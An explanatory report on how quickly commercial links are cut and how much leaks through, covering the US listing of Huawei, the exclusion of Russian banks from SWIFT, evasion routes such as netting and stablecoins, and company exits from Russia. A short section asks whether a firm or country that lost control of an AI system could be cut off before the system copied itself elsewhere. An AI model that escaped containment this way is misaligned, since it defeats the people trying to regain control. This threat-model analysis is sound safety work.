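# How fast commercial links can be cut and how much gets through: Russia, Huawei and the isolation of an AI failure

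## What was cut off, and how speed and leakage are measured

A *cut-off* is the deliberate, rapid ending of a commercial link with a named firm or country. The link may be a flow of payments, parts, software or services, or the ownership of a business. The *target* is the firm, bank, sector or country being cut off. Embargoes are old, but since 2019 governments and companies have several times attempted cut-offs of targets that were large and closely tied into world trade. Most of the evidence comes from three cases: the United States acted against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the European Union and its allies acted against Russian banks, and foreign companies left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These cases also offer some evidence on the newer problem of isolating a firm or country where people have lost control of an AI system.

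### The three episodes

On 15 May 2019 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) announced that it would add Huawei, which it called the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, to its Entity List. Its grounds included an indictment that accused Huawei of arranging forbidden financial services for Iran. The listing took effect the next day. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), also covered 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories. The listing was meant to stop the supply of American technology to Huawei and these affiliates.

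The Entity List is a register of foreign companies, institutes and people who may not receive certain goods, software or technology without a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, and has since widened the grounds for listing. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. For Huawei, the licence requirement applied to every item under US export rules, with a presumption that the Bureau would refuse. It also bound foreign companies that shipped such items to Huawei from a third country.

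An American company may still deal with a firm on the Entity List, and a bank may still wire money to that firm as long as the payment does not finance an unlawful export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

The second episode concerns SWIFT, a messaging service for banks. Its member institutions founded it in 1973 to replace telex, and own it as a cooperative under Belgian law. In 2021 it carried an average of 42 million messages a day among more than 11,000 banks, according to *Russia’s war on Ukraine*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022). When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another abroad, the first bank sends the second a standard message with the payment instructions. The money moves separately, as the banks debit and credit the accounts they hold with each other or with an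 intermediary. SWIFT, as DLA Piper explains, holds no funds, manages no accounts and does no clearing or settlement. A bank cut off from SWIFT therefore keeps its accounts at other banks but loses the quick, standard way to send instructions about them.

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022), issued on 26 February, the leaders of the Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States committed to removing "selected Russian banks" from the Swift messaging system. The EU's member governments made this binding through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), which they adopted on 1 March and published the next day. The regulation prohibited financial messaging services, from 12 March, to seven named banks and to any Russian entity more than half owned by one of them. Swift says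 it has no authority to make sanctions decisions but must obey EU law because it is a Belgian company. Swift (2022) confirmed that it disconnected the seven banks on 12 March. The list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, and Gazprombank, because Europe paid for Russian oil and gas mainly through them. On 14 June, after a second regulation on 3 June, Swift disconnected three more Russian banks, which the European Commission (2022) named as Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and Russian Agricultural Bank.

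The third cut-off began in February 2022, when foreign companies started to close, suspend or sell their Russian businesses. Nobody ordered it as a whole, and each decision bound only the company that made it. A team at Yale University under Jeffrey Sonnenfeld tracked the companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2022) includes the team's statement that most of those that pulled back did so "voluntarily", going further than sanctions required. "Mostly voluntary" is probably the fairest description, since the OECD lists reputational pressure and ethical considerations among the motives, but also trouble with international payments, foreign capital and logistics, all of which sanctions had made worse. Some companies gave up ownership and sales altogether, while others paused new investment and kept selling.

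### Who is bound, and by what

Sanctions target a person or an organisation. For example, a government names a bank and forbids everyone within its jurisdiction to deal with that bank in specified ways. The EU's 2022 measure banned only messaging, so a European bank that used telex instead would not have broken that article, though other sanctions might have prohibited this. According to Swift, the EU widened the messaging ban into a ban on transactions with the listed institutions only in July 2025.

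Export controls apply to items, so a licence requirement follows an American chip or program across borders and binds whoever holds it. It doesn't cover products with no connection to US technology. Companies that withdraw voluntarily have no legal duty to do so, and can delay the withdrawal, reverse it or complete only part of it. The target's government can also obstruct a withdrawal. Russia.Post's *Exits of Foreign Firms from the Russian Market Down to a Trickle* (2026) reports that conditions set by the Russian state have made it nearly impossible to sell a business there.

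The two legal instruments also differ in how they treat a target's subsidiaries. The EU's ban automatically covered Russian subsidiaries that were more than 50% owned by a target. An Entity List entry does not by itself cover a listed firm's legally separate subsidiaries, so the Bureau had to name 68 Huawei affiliates individually to keep Huawei from using them for evasion, as it expected. In September 2025 the Bureau published a rule extending the list to affiliates, but it suspended the rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

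A cut-off can also affect dealings that the order itself doesn't prohibit, in two ways. *Secondary sanctions* are penalties that a government threatens against third parties in other countries if they keep dealing with the target. Similar pressure may explain why SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018. SWIFT said it acted to protect the stability of the financial system, but Lemmon, in *Russian banks’ disconnection from SWIFT is a hammer blow*, cautiously attributes the suspension to pressure from Washington. *Over-compliance* means stopping business earlier or more widely than the law requires, out of caution or because of public pressure. Much of the corporate departure from Russia was over-compliance. Regulators sometimes encourage it. The Bureau tells exporters to treat any transaction with a listed firm as a red flag, including transactions the Bureau permits.

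### Three intervals

The *notice period* runs from the announcement of a cut-off to the date it takes effect. For Huawei it was one day. International Trade Insights (2019) reports that under the Commerce Department's press release of 15 May, the listing was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, due on 21 May, but that a copy posted on 16 May made it effective at once. The National Law Review (2019) suggests that officials may have feared a rush to fill orders if the listing took effect later.

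The EU, by contrast, gave notice before its SWIFT ban took effect. In *Ukraine* (2022), a press release of 2 March, the European Commission explained the ten days before the ban as a "brief transition period" for SWIFT and other operators, meant to limit harm to European businesses and markets. Notice lets the side imposing a ban disconnect in an orderly way, but it also gives the target the same time to prepare. Counted from the joint statement of 26 February, the notice was fourteen days, which is the better figure for Russia as a country. That statement named no banks, so ten days, counted from the publication of the list on 2 March, is the better figure for a particular bank.

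*Closing time* runs from the announcement until direct traffic has fallen to its new low. It can be much longer than the notice period, because a binding date rarely stops everything. Days after the Huawei listing, the Bureau issued a temporary general licence for some limited kinds of export, which JD Supra dates to 22 May 2019, and it was still extending that licence a year later. The new low can be identified only after traffic has stopped falling. For company exits from Russia, the starting point is also arguable because there was no common announcement, so the invasion of 24 February 2022 is usually used instead. The end point depends on what counts as leaving. The KSE Institute (2026), a research centre in Kyiv that keeps a database of foreign companies in Russia, separates those that have completely exited (565 by July 2026) from those that have only declared that they will. Companies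 can take years to move from the second group to the first. Citigroup completed the sale of its Russian bank in the first half of 2026, according to the Kyiv School of Economics.

*Recovery time* runs until the target has regained most of the lost function by other means. If "most" means more than half, a firm whose capacity fell from 100 to 40 has recovered when its capacity passes 70.

### Two measures of what is left

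*Remaining flow* is the share of the earlier traffic on the link that still passes after the cut-off. *Remaining function* is the share of what the link let the target do that it can still do by any means. The two can differ widely. Suppose a phone maker used to buy 100 chips a month from one foreign supplier. After the cut-off, it gets 10 a month from that supplier under licence, 20 of the same chips through a trader in a third country, 30 from a domestic factory and 15 from its own warehouse. Remaining flow is 10%. If the domestic chips are as good, remaining function is 75%, and it drops to 60% when the warehouse is empty.

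*Leakage* is whatever continues against the purpose of the cut-off, directly or by another route. In the example, the 20 chips from the trader are leakage. *Rerouting* is getting the same good through a third party or third country. *Substitution* is replacing the lost good with a different one, made at home or supplied by someone else, as with the 30 domestic chips. An *exemption* is a flow that the authorities left open on purpose. The 10 licensed chips are exempt and belong in a separate column.

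Real cases are less clear-cut, but we can settle most of them by asking whether, after the binding date, something the cut-off was meant to stop still reaches the target from outside without permission.

Anyone assessing a cut-off has to name its target first, because that choice alone can decide the result. Lemmon counts 291 Russian institutions on SWIFT, of which the first order named seven. When a European utility pays for Russian gas through Gazprombank over SWIFT, the payment is exempted and is not leakage, however much money it brings Russia, because the Council left that channel open deliberately. The payment still counts towards remaining flow if the measure is all Russian traffic. The Council exempted whole banks and not energy payments as such. An exemption by purpose would have been hard to run over SWIFT, which does not monitor the messages that its users send. An importer of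 machinery could therefore have moved its account from VTB, one of the seven, to Sberbank and gone on paying suppliers over SWIFT. That would count as success if the target was VTB, which would have lost a customer, but as leakage by rerouting if the target was Russia, even though nobody would have broken the law.

A stockpile bought before the deadline does not count as leakage, because the goods crossed while the trade was still lawful. But it does keep remaining function up, since eight months' worth of chips can hold function near 100% for eight months even with remaining flow at zero. Stockpiling is the main drawback of a long notice period. Goods that arrive after the deadline under a transitional clause count as exempted. The Huawei rule let through shipments already on their way on 16 May 2019. WilmerHale describes a later rule, from May 2020, that allowed about four months to deliver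 certain items already in production.

Selling a subsidiary to a local manager who keeps trading is harder to classify. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold its Russian business, including a plant with 4,000 employees, to the Russian car dealer group Avilon (Business Report, 2023). Such a sale ends the ownership link, and there is no leakage if nothing else crosses the border. But the buildings, machines and trained staff stay, so the target may keep most of the business's function. If the former parent keeps sending parts, software or technical help after declaring its exit, those deliveries are leakage, and a database that records only ownership will not show them.

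A replacement that the target builds itself is substitution as long as it runs on the target's own resources. Russia had built a messaging system, SPFS, by 2014. Stamegna and Boehm give it about 400 users and describe it as working within Russia. Lemmon adds that it ran only in weekday working hours and carried messages of at most 20 kilobytes, against 10 megabytes on SWIFT. When two Russian banks use it to pay each other, nothing reaches them from outside, and stricter enforcement abroad would not change that. The leaders who announced the SWIFT measure wanted the banks "disconnected from the international financial system", so cross-border payments that continue by another messaging route are leakage. That would include payments between VTB and a foreign bank that joined SPFS to keep doing business with it. The Huawei listing had a narrower purpose, to restrict American technology, so a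 part from a supplier that used none was substitution.

### The question for AI

*Loss of control* means a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. If that happened in one firm, sector or country, could others cut off its payments, chips, software, cloud computing or network connections in time? They would have to do so before the system spread or did serious harm, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take. Leakage would also matter more than it does for sanctions. Sanctions on a bank can work even if a tenth of the traffic still passes, because their aim is to impose costs. But one open connection might be enough for an AI system that could copy itself elsewhere, and chips already installed would serve as a stockpile.

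| Cut-off | Announced | In effect | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Entity List | 15 May 2019 | 16 May 2019 | Temporary licence published 22 May 2019; further rule 15 May 2020 |
| SWIFT, first seven Russian banks | 26 February 2022 | 12 March 2022 | List of banks published 2 March 2022 |
| SWIFT, Sberbank and two others | 3 June 2022 (regulation published) | 14 June 2022 | – |
| Company exits from Russia | No common date | No binding date | Invasion of Ukraine 24 February 2022 |

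## Cutting banks off from a shared service: Russia and SWIFT

Exclusion from SWIFT worked very fast against the banks the EU named, but much less well against Russia as a whole. Euro payments through those banks had almost stopped before the first ban took effect in March 2022. Russian companies still paid for imports and collected money for exports, using other banks and other currencies. In late 2026 the EU was still adding banks to its list.

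### From seven banks to more than a hundred

The first seven banks were VTB, Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank and the state development bank VEB. The ban on them took effect on Saturday 12 March 2022, so their first working day without SWIFT was Monday 14 March. The second round, which included Sberbank, followed on 14 June after eleven days' notice.

Sberbank thus stayed connected for 94 days longer than VTB. This left a wide gap in the cutoff, because Sberbank handled about 23% of Russia's export transactions in 2016, more than any other bank, according to *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, a draft paper by Jiao and Wei based on customs records.

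After June 2022 the EU did not change the list for more than two and a half years. It then added 13 banks in February 2025, 22 in July and five in October. In July it also widened the ban from messages to all transactions. The twentieth sanctions package added 20 banks in April 2026, bringing the total to 70, according to the European Commission (2026). In July 2026 the EU extended the transaction ban to 33 more institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto, banks*. Crypto Valley Journal's *EU sanctions package targets crypto services of entire third countries* reports that these were mostly small and regional banks and that they also lost access to SWIFT.

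| Adopted | Banks added | Running total | Ban covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | 7 | 7 | Messaging |
| 3 June 2022 | 3 | 10 | Messaging |
| 24 February 2025 | 13 | 23 | Messaging |
| 18 July 2025 | 22 | 45 | All transactions |
| 23 October 2025 | 5 | 50 | All transactions |
| 23 April 2026 | 20 | 70 | All transactions |
| 23 July 2026 | 33 | 103 | All transactions |
| Proposed 23 November 2026 | about 60 | – | All transactions |

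Published counts of the excluded banks differ widely. Academic papers usually give ten, which was right until February 2025. Jiao and Wei's remark that no SWIFT sanctions followed the second round is out of date. *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, gives 93 disconnected institutions. The EU's list stood at 45 or 50 in the second half of 2025, so banks added after the first ten account for only about half of the gap between ten and 93.

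The rest might be subsidiaries, which the EU's ban covers without naming them, or institutions that closed, merged or lost their connection for other reasons. This is a guess, because the Ukrainian release gives no list or source. Ukraine is also a party to the war and has an interest in showing that sanctions work. It is safest to read 93 as a claim about how many Russian institutions no longer use SWIFT, for whatever reason.

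Politics explains much of the slow pace after 2022, because all 27 EU governments must agree to each round of sanctions. In the first week of the invasion, they turned a joint statement into a binding list in three days. But the April 2026 package passed only after Slovakia and Hungary dropped their objections once oil was flowing again through the Druzhba pipeline, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Calls New EU Sanctions ‘Unlawful’*.

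Governments also bargain over individual banks. In November 2026 Bulgaria asked the other governments to spare two Bulgarian-owned banks, the 141st and 276th largest in Russia, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *България е поискала още две руски банки да не бъдат санкционирани*. The Bulgarian foreign minister argued that the Russian state would take over the banks, so the sanction would give Russia an asset. France had a third small bank removed, according to the same report. All three banks are small, but each could take on customers from an excluded bank.

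### What happened to euro payments

Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, provide the best measurement of how exclusion affected the banks themselves. They used confidential daily records from TARGET2, which handled about 350,000 payments a day and was the system through which European banks settled euro payments with one another until March 2023. Each bank's identifier code includes its country, so they could pick out the Russian accounts and compare those of sanctioned banks with the rest, day by day, from January 2021 to March 2023.

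Russian banks could not join TARGET2 themselves. Each used a *correspondent bank* in the EU, which held an account for it and settled payments on its behalf. An excluded bank could still have appeared in the data if it had sent instructions to its correspondent without SWIFT, for instance by secure fax. A fall to nearly zero in these records therefore means that the payments stopped as well as the SWIFT messages.

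Comparing the excluded banks with other Russian banks, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of whatever hit all of them at once. Suppose an excluded bank and an unlisted one each handled €100 million a day before the war. Afterwards the unlisted bank handles €60 million and the excluded bank €60,000. War and general caution explain the drop to €60 million, so only the further drop from €60 million to €60,000, or 99.9%, counts as the effect of the sanction.

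In simplified form, the authors' equation is:

flow = exp(β × S + bank effect + day effect) × error

S is 1 on days when a sanction applies to the bank and 0 on other days. The bank effect absorbs lasting differences between banks, and the day effect absorbs anything that affected all Russian payments that day. The full version has a separate β for each of three EU sanctions: a ban on raising money in EU capital markets, exclusion from SWIFT, and an asset freeze. A fourth β covers the days between the announcement of a bank's exclusion and its start.

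When S goes from 0 to 1, the expected flow changes by a factor of e^β. For incoming payments in the days before exclusion took effect, Drott and colleagues estimate β at −4.709. Since e^(−4.709) is about 0.009, only 0.9% of the expected flow remained, a fall of 99.1%. The standard error is 0.671, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the fall at roughly 96.6% to 99.8%. After exclusion the coefficient is about −10.0, so about €44 of every €1 million expected remained, which they report as a fall of 99.9%. Outgoing payments fell by almost the same proportions in both periods.

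So euro payments stopped before the notice period ended. Banks had good reason to stop early, because a payment sent two days before the deadline might need a query, a correction or a refund after the channel for handling it had closed.

The SWIFT announcement may not have caused the early stop by itself. The EU had frozen the assets of Bank Rossiya, Promsvyazbank and VEB on 23 February, and the United States had put its own blocking sanctions on VTB and others of the seven banks in the same week. The equation has a term for the EU's asset freezes but none for the American measures, which probably account for some of the 99%. For anyone planning a cut-off, the figure therefore shows how fast a coordinated package worked, of which SWIFT was one part.

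The number of banking relationships shrank more slowly than the value of payments. Converted in the same way, the paper's coefficients imply that during the notice period an excluded bank received money from about 88% fewer counterpart banks and sent it to about 93% fewer. Both declines reached about 99% or more after the ban took effect. A few banks seem to have kept up small payments until the last day.

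The estimated effect of SWIFT exclusion is still about 99.8% in a stricter test that follows each pair of banks separately. The estimated effect of the capital-market ban disappears in that test. In the main specification, banks under the ban lost 88% of incoming payments, which would be a striking case of over-compliance because the ban did not forbid payments.

The comparison may slightly overstate VTB's loss, because any customers who moved from VTB to unlisted banks would have raised payments through those banks and widened the gap between the two groups. But even if payments through the unlisted banks had doubled, VTB's own fall would still round to 99.99%. The paper also compares the unlisted Russian banks with banks in neighbouring countries and in most cases finds no clear difference.

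The limits of the data are more serious for the question of leakage, because the data cover only euro payments in one settlement system. They exclude payments in yuan and payments through China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS). If a trading company in Dubai paid for a Russian importer, the payment would not count as Russian, because the identifier code would show an Emirati bank. The paper warns that it cannot rule out evasion through other payment systems.

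### Payments that came back

Payment records from outside TARGET2 look less clear-cut. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2022), in *The impact of sanctions on cross-border transactions*, analysed 560,721 transactions with a Russian connection from July 2021 to November 2022. They wrote the paper for a data company, which had received the records from an international network of banks that wanted to know how exposed the network was to sanctions risk. Banks that order such a check are probably more careful than most, as the paper notes, so the sample may overstate compliance.

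Between early February and late March 2022, the share of the sample's money that went to newly sanctioned banks fell by more than 85%. From April to October, that share ranged from 0.01% to 0.15%. The fall is smaller than the one in TARGET2, but the two figures measure different things. "Sanctioned" here means any bank that the United States, Britain or the EU listed between 24 February and 6 April, including banks that stayed on SWIFT. The study had no comparison group.

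Payments in the other direction, from newly sanctioned banks to other banks, fell for two months, then returned to their pre-invasion level in May and July 2022. The energy exemption appears to explain the recovery. More than 90% of the money in those two peaks went to a single Russian bank that had kept its access because it handled oil and gas payments. Before the invasion, that bank had received on average 18% of the flows in the network. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood had first suspected a weakness in compliance systems, since a bank may find it easier to stop its own customers from sending money than to check where incoming money comes from.

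This shows how exempting a whole bank, rather than only its energy payments, can let other payments through. The gas payments are exempted flows and everything else that moved to that bank is leakage, but the records do not separate the two. The exemption narrowed in November 2024, when the United States put blocking sanctions on Gazprombank, one of the main banks that Europe had spared.

Incoming payments to all banks in Russia, sanctioned or not, fell by 83% from February to March 2022 and later settled at about 16% of their earlier value. Outgoing payments fell by 95% by April but recovered to 66% of February's value by October. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood give no cause for this recovery, and encrypted personal details in the records limited how closely they could examine it. Importers paying foreign suppliers or people moving savings abroad could explain it.

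The destinations changed as well. In the two months before February 2022, banks in Cyprus received 64% of the money leaving Russian banks in the sample. After the invasion, banks in Austria received the most, with 42%, followed by Germany with 18% and Turkey with 7%. Final recipients in Turkey got 21% of the money, those in Cyprus 11% and those in the United Arab Emirates 7%. Many payments therefore passed through a bank in one country on behalf of a customer in another, as one would expect if senders were looking for banks that would still accept Russian money.

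### What the banks' customers lost

Jiao and Wei used Russian customs records from January 2020 to December 2023 to study whether companies that used a sanctioned bank such as VTB could still trade. The bank behind a shipment is recorded only for 2016 and 2017, so they assigned each company to its main bank of 2017. That information was five years old when the sanctions came, but nearly 90% of companies used a single bank for trade with a given country, and 91% had the same main bank a year later. If a company had since changed banks, the error would probably make the estimated effects too small.

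The paper then compared clients of excluded banks with other banks' clients that traded the same product with the same country in the same month. It did the same for clients of Western-owned banks in Russia, many of which announced in March 2022 that they would leave (the section on company exits covers the sale of their subsidiaries). The table gives the estimated changes, with the figures for non-Western countries converted from the coefficients.

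| Clients of | Imports from the West | Exports to the West | Imports from elsewhere | Exports to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks excluded in March 2022 | −24% | −19% | −8% | about 0 |
| Banks excluded in June 2022 | −37% | −17% | +6% | −7% |
| Western-owned banks, after the invasion | −49% | −23% | −27% | −13% |

In their introduction, Jiao and Wei describe "the West" as the EU and the United States, but their grouping of countries also includes Britain, Japan, South Korea and several others.

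The departure of Western banks, which no government had ordered, thus did more than either round of exclusion. By the draft's estimates, Russia lost about $66 billion a year in imports across all trading partners, some $40 billion of it because of the Western banks' departure. These banks had mattered most to importers, and Citibank alone handled nearly 15% of Russia's import transactions in 2016. Imports from the West fell by about 50% among clients of Western banks that shrank their Russian business, compared with about 20% among clients of those that expanded it.

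That pattern supports the paper's explanation, but another is possible. Western banks in Russia presumably served many Russian subsidiaries of Western companies, and those companies were leaving at the same time. A carmaker that closes its Russian plant stops importing parts whether or not Citibank stays. Controls for product, country and month would not remove this effect, because each company decides for itself whether to leave. The $40 billion is best treated as the combined effect of banks and their clients leaving.

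The estimates are also a weaker guide to Russia's total trade than they seem. If a client of VTB stops importing Italian pumps and a client of an unlisted bank takes over the business, the 24% would include the first client's loss even though Russia as a whole has lost no trade. Conversely, a loss that hit all importers equally would not show up in the estimates.

### How a link can close while its function survives

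Euro payments through the excluded banks fell by 99.9%, while their customers' trade with the West fell by a fifth to a third. Trade could fall much less than payments because the ban cut only particular banks off from SWIFT, and their customers could use any bank that still had access. A company that moved its account to an unlisted bank lost only the time and trouble of changing banks.

A similar gap appears for the country as a whole. According to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, Russian users sent 70 million SWIFT messages in 2022, 55.5% fewer than the year before, then 24 million in 2023 and 18 million in 2024. These figures imply about 157 million messages in 2021, so traffic in 2024 was about 11% of its 2021 level. Some of the lost messages were domestic ones that Russian banks moved to the country's own system, so losing them did Russia little harm. Re: Russia, a website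 that publishes analysis of Russian politics and the economy, estimates that more than $700 billion of trade still flows through alternative payment channels.

Russian companies and banks used several such channels, often together.

The simplest way around the exclusions was to use banks that were still connected to SWIFT, which needed no new technology. When the EU sanctioned small and regional banks in July 2026, Crypto Valley Journal noted that part of the severed payment flows had most recently run through them. The first exclusions had pushed business to this second tier of banks, and the EU did not sanction them until more than four years later.

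*Yuan and roubles.* A payment in dollars normally passes through a bank in the United States, and a payment in euros through one in Europe, but a payment in yuan needs neither. According to Russian central bank figures cited by Re: Russia, the yuan's share of Russian export payments rose from less than 1% to 16% during 2022, and its share of import payments from 4% to about 23% by early 2023. By December 2023 both shares were 35–37%. Jiao and Wei also find that the use of non-Western currencies weakened the effect of financial sanctions on trade with non-Western countries. They find no significant role for barter, which the Russian government has promoted with a handbook and some publicity.

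*Other messaging systems.* Within Russia, institutions must now use the country's own messaging system, SPFS. Abroad it has grown slowly, from 557 connected organisations in 20 countries in January 2024 to 584 in 24 countries by April 2025. About 30 Russian banks had joined China's CIPS by mid-2023, but only as indirect participants, so each payment needs a Chinese bank that is a direct participant and willing to pass it on.

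*Netting.* Suppose a Russian metals exporter earns $10 million in China and a Russian importer wants $10 million of Chinese machines. The exporter leaves its earnings in China and uses them to pay the machine maker, and the importer pays the exporter in roubles inside Russia. Both sellers have been paid, and no payment has crossed the border. Large Russian banks have organised such matches on a big scale under the name "Chinese track". The head of Russia's financial monitoring agency told President Putin that these settlements take a few days and cost about as much as a SWIFT transfer. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Re: Russia cites an independent economist with a similar view. Netting depends on exports and imports of roughly equal value with the same partner, so it suits trade with China better than trade with a country that only buys or only sells.

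An *intermediary* is a company in a third country that buys or sells in its own name and passes the money on. For example, Indian buyers of Russian raw materials have paid dirhams into accounts in Dubai, and the money then went to Russia in another currency or as goods. A later section covers the goods that move this way.

*Stablecoins.* A stablecoin is a crypto token whose issuer promises to keep it equal in value to an ordinary currency. The largest Russian project is A7A5, a token worth one rouble. Its backers issue it in Kyrgyzstan against deposits at Promsvyazbank, one of the first seven banks excluded from SWIFT. An importer can buy tokens with roubles, send them to a digital wallet abroad and exchange them there for money the supplier accepts. Ilan Shor, the fugitive Moldovan businessman who owns the A7 exchange, told Putin that $68 billion had moved through A7A5 in ten months of 2025.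 If all of that had paid for trade, it would be more than a tenth of Russia's total trade. The true share is probably much lower, since the figure comes from the exchange's owner and the same money can change hands several times.

Most of these routes count as leakage if the target is Russia. Netting is harder to classify because goods cross the border without any money crossing it.

All of these channels have drawbacks. Every extra intermediary takes a fee and can fail, freeze the money or steal it. Exporters who can sell only to a few countries must accept lower prices. Russia now depends on China as a buyer, a supplier and a payment centre, so a change of policy in Beijing could disrupt much of its trade. Re: Russia also stresses that these channels move payments but provide little credit or investment. When the Russian finance ministry issued bonds worth 20 billion yuan in December 2025,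 the main buyers were Russian banks and exporters that already held yuan. Russia had regained most of its ability to make trade payments within about two years, but not its access to long-term finance.

### The threat to banks in other countries

Until late 2023, a bank in Istanbul or Guangzhou that handled ordinary Russian payments faced limited risk. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the US Treasury to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, or freeze its assets there, if the bank handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. In June 2024, the Treasury widened its definition of that base to include everyone it had blocked under its main sanctions order on Russia, including VTB and Sberbank.

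These were secondary sanctions, and they were powerful because a Turkish or Chinese bank with international customers needs dollar accounts, and its dollar business is usually worth far more than its Russian business. The threat therefore changed banks' behaviour before the Treasury had to carry it out. In early 2024 banks in both countries began to return Russian payments, close accounts and demand proof of what the goods were for. Russian importers complained of waits of several weeks, and Turkish exports to Russia fell. Many banks refused even payments that the order did not cover, because they could not easily tell a military part from a civilian one.

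Russia's trade with China continued, but on worse terms. According to Re: Russia, large Chinese state banks now generally do not work with Russia, while smaller ones ask for high fees or complicated collateral. Payments moved to small banks that have no American business and so have little to lose from an American threat.

The currency figures fit this account. From the start of 2024, the share of Russian imports paid for in yuan and other "friendly" currencies stopped rising and settled at about 30%, while the rouble's share rose towards 55%. Re: Russia attributes the rouble's rise to netting, because the Russian half of each match is paid in roubles. Importers who could no longer get a yuan payment through a Chinese bank had a strong reason to switch to a method that didn't require one. But the timing is at most suggestive. The TARGET2 data end in March 2023 and Jiao and Wei's customs records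 end in December 2023, so neither study can show the threat's effect.

The EU has since adopted a similar approach. In April 2026 it banned transactions with four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan that had helped Russia get around sanctions or connected to SPFS, and in July it added a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS and three other banks outside Russia. This may explain why so few foreign institutions have joined SPFS, since a bank that connects to serve Russian customers can lose its European ones. The EU also banned dealings in A7A5 in October 2025, extended the ban to all Russian crypto service providers in April 2026, and in July gave itself the power to block the crypto services of an entire third country.

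By then the EU had sanctioned more than 100 of the 213 Russian lenders with international connections, according to Crypto Valley Journal. On 16 November 2026 it froze the assets of nearly 50 more banks and financial institutions, according to Report's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service titled its announcement *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks*. A week later the Commission proposed removing about 60 more banks from SWIFT. All 27 governments still had to agree, which can take weeks and often changes the text, according to Associated Press' *EU proposes sweeping new Russia sanctions targeting banks, crypto and sports events* (2026). These banks have had far longer to prepare than VTB, which had ten days in March 2022.

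## Cutting a company off from parts and software: Huawei

The United States needed three rules and sixteen months to stop foreign factories from making advanced chips for Huawei. Each rule took effect within a day of its announcement, but the first two left Huawei a legal way to keep buying, and it used the time to stockpile. After the last deadline, in September 2020, its phone business collapsed. By 2025 the company's revenue had almost returned to its peak, though its best chips still lagged behind those it had bought from Taiwan in 2020.

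### The listing of May 2019

The Entity List entry covered American goods and foreign goods with more than a *de minimis* (minimal) share of American content, as JD Supra explains. For China the limit was 25% of the item's value. A $400 circuit board from Malaysia needed a licence if it contained $120 worth of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $80 worth.

American suppliers quickly stopped selling to Huawei. PhoneArena's *Huawei built up a year's worth of chip inventory expecting a ban* names Qualcomm, Intel, Xilinx, Qorvo and the British chip designer Arm among the companies that cut ties while the first temporary licence was still running. Part of the initial drop in trade came from suppliers going further than the law required. The memory-chip maker Micron resumed some shipments in June 2019, within six weeks of the listing, after concluding that the listing did not cover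 them. Arm later decided that it could keep licensing designs that originated in Britain.

The largest gap was in chips that Huawei designed itself. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processors for its phones and base stations, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made them. HiSilicon used American design software and TSMC used American machines, but the finished chips contained too little American material to reach the 25% limit, so TSMC could legally keep supplying Huawei.

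On 20 May, four days after the listing took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security also permitted part of the direct trade again. Its *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed 90 days of dealings for four purposes: running existing networks, updating phones already on sale, reporting security flaws to Huawei and developing 5G standards. It did not cover parts for new products. The Bureau extended the licence repeatedly, and the last extension, in the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran until 13 August 2020, almost fifteen months after the licence was first issued.

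The extensions mainly protected Huawei's customers, some of them American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) reports that when the Bureau asked for comments on the licence in March 2020, all thirteen companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep it. An association of rural carriers said up to a quarter of them ran Huawei equipment. Congress had authorised $1 billion to replace it, but the work was technically difficult and would take time. Most of the twelve individuals and anonymous writers who replied wanted the licence to end at once.

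This exempted trade shows how a cut-off can take longer than planned because the side imposing it depends on the target's products.

### The rule of May 2020: Huawei's own designs

A *foundry* is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Commerce Department said in an announcement of 15 May 2020, carried by the transport trade journal AJOT, that Huawei was undermining the listing by ordering chips from overseas foundries that used American equipment.

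To fix this, the Bureau widened the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods because of the technology used to make them. *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the older version applied only to the products of a few highly controlled technologies and only to shipments to a few countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) added a version just for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates.

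Under the new version, a foreign-made item needed an American licence if Huawei or an affiliate had produced or designed it and it was the product of specified American software, technology or factory equipment. For example, Huawei's affiliate HiSilicon designed phone processors that TSMC made in Taiwan. If even one essential machine on the production line, including testing equipment, derived from the specified American technology, TSMC needed a licence to send the chips to Huawei, even if they contained no American parts. The rule applied only if the seller knew that the chips were going to Huawei.

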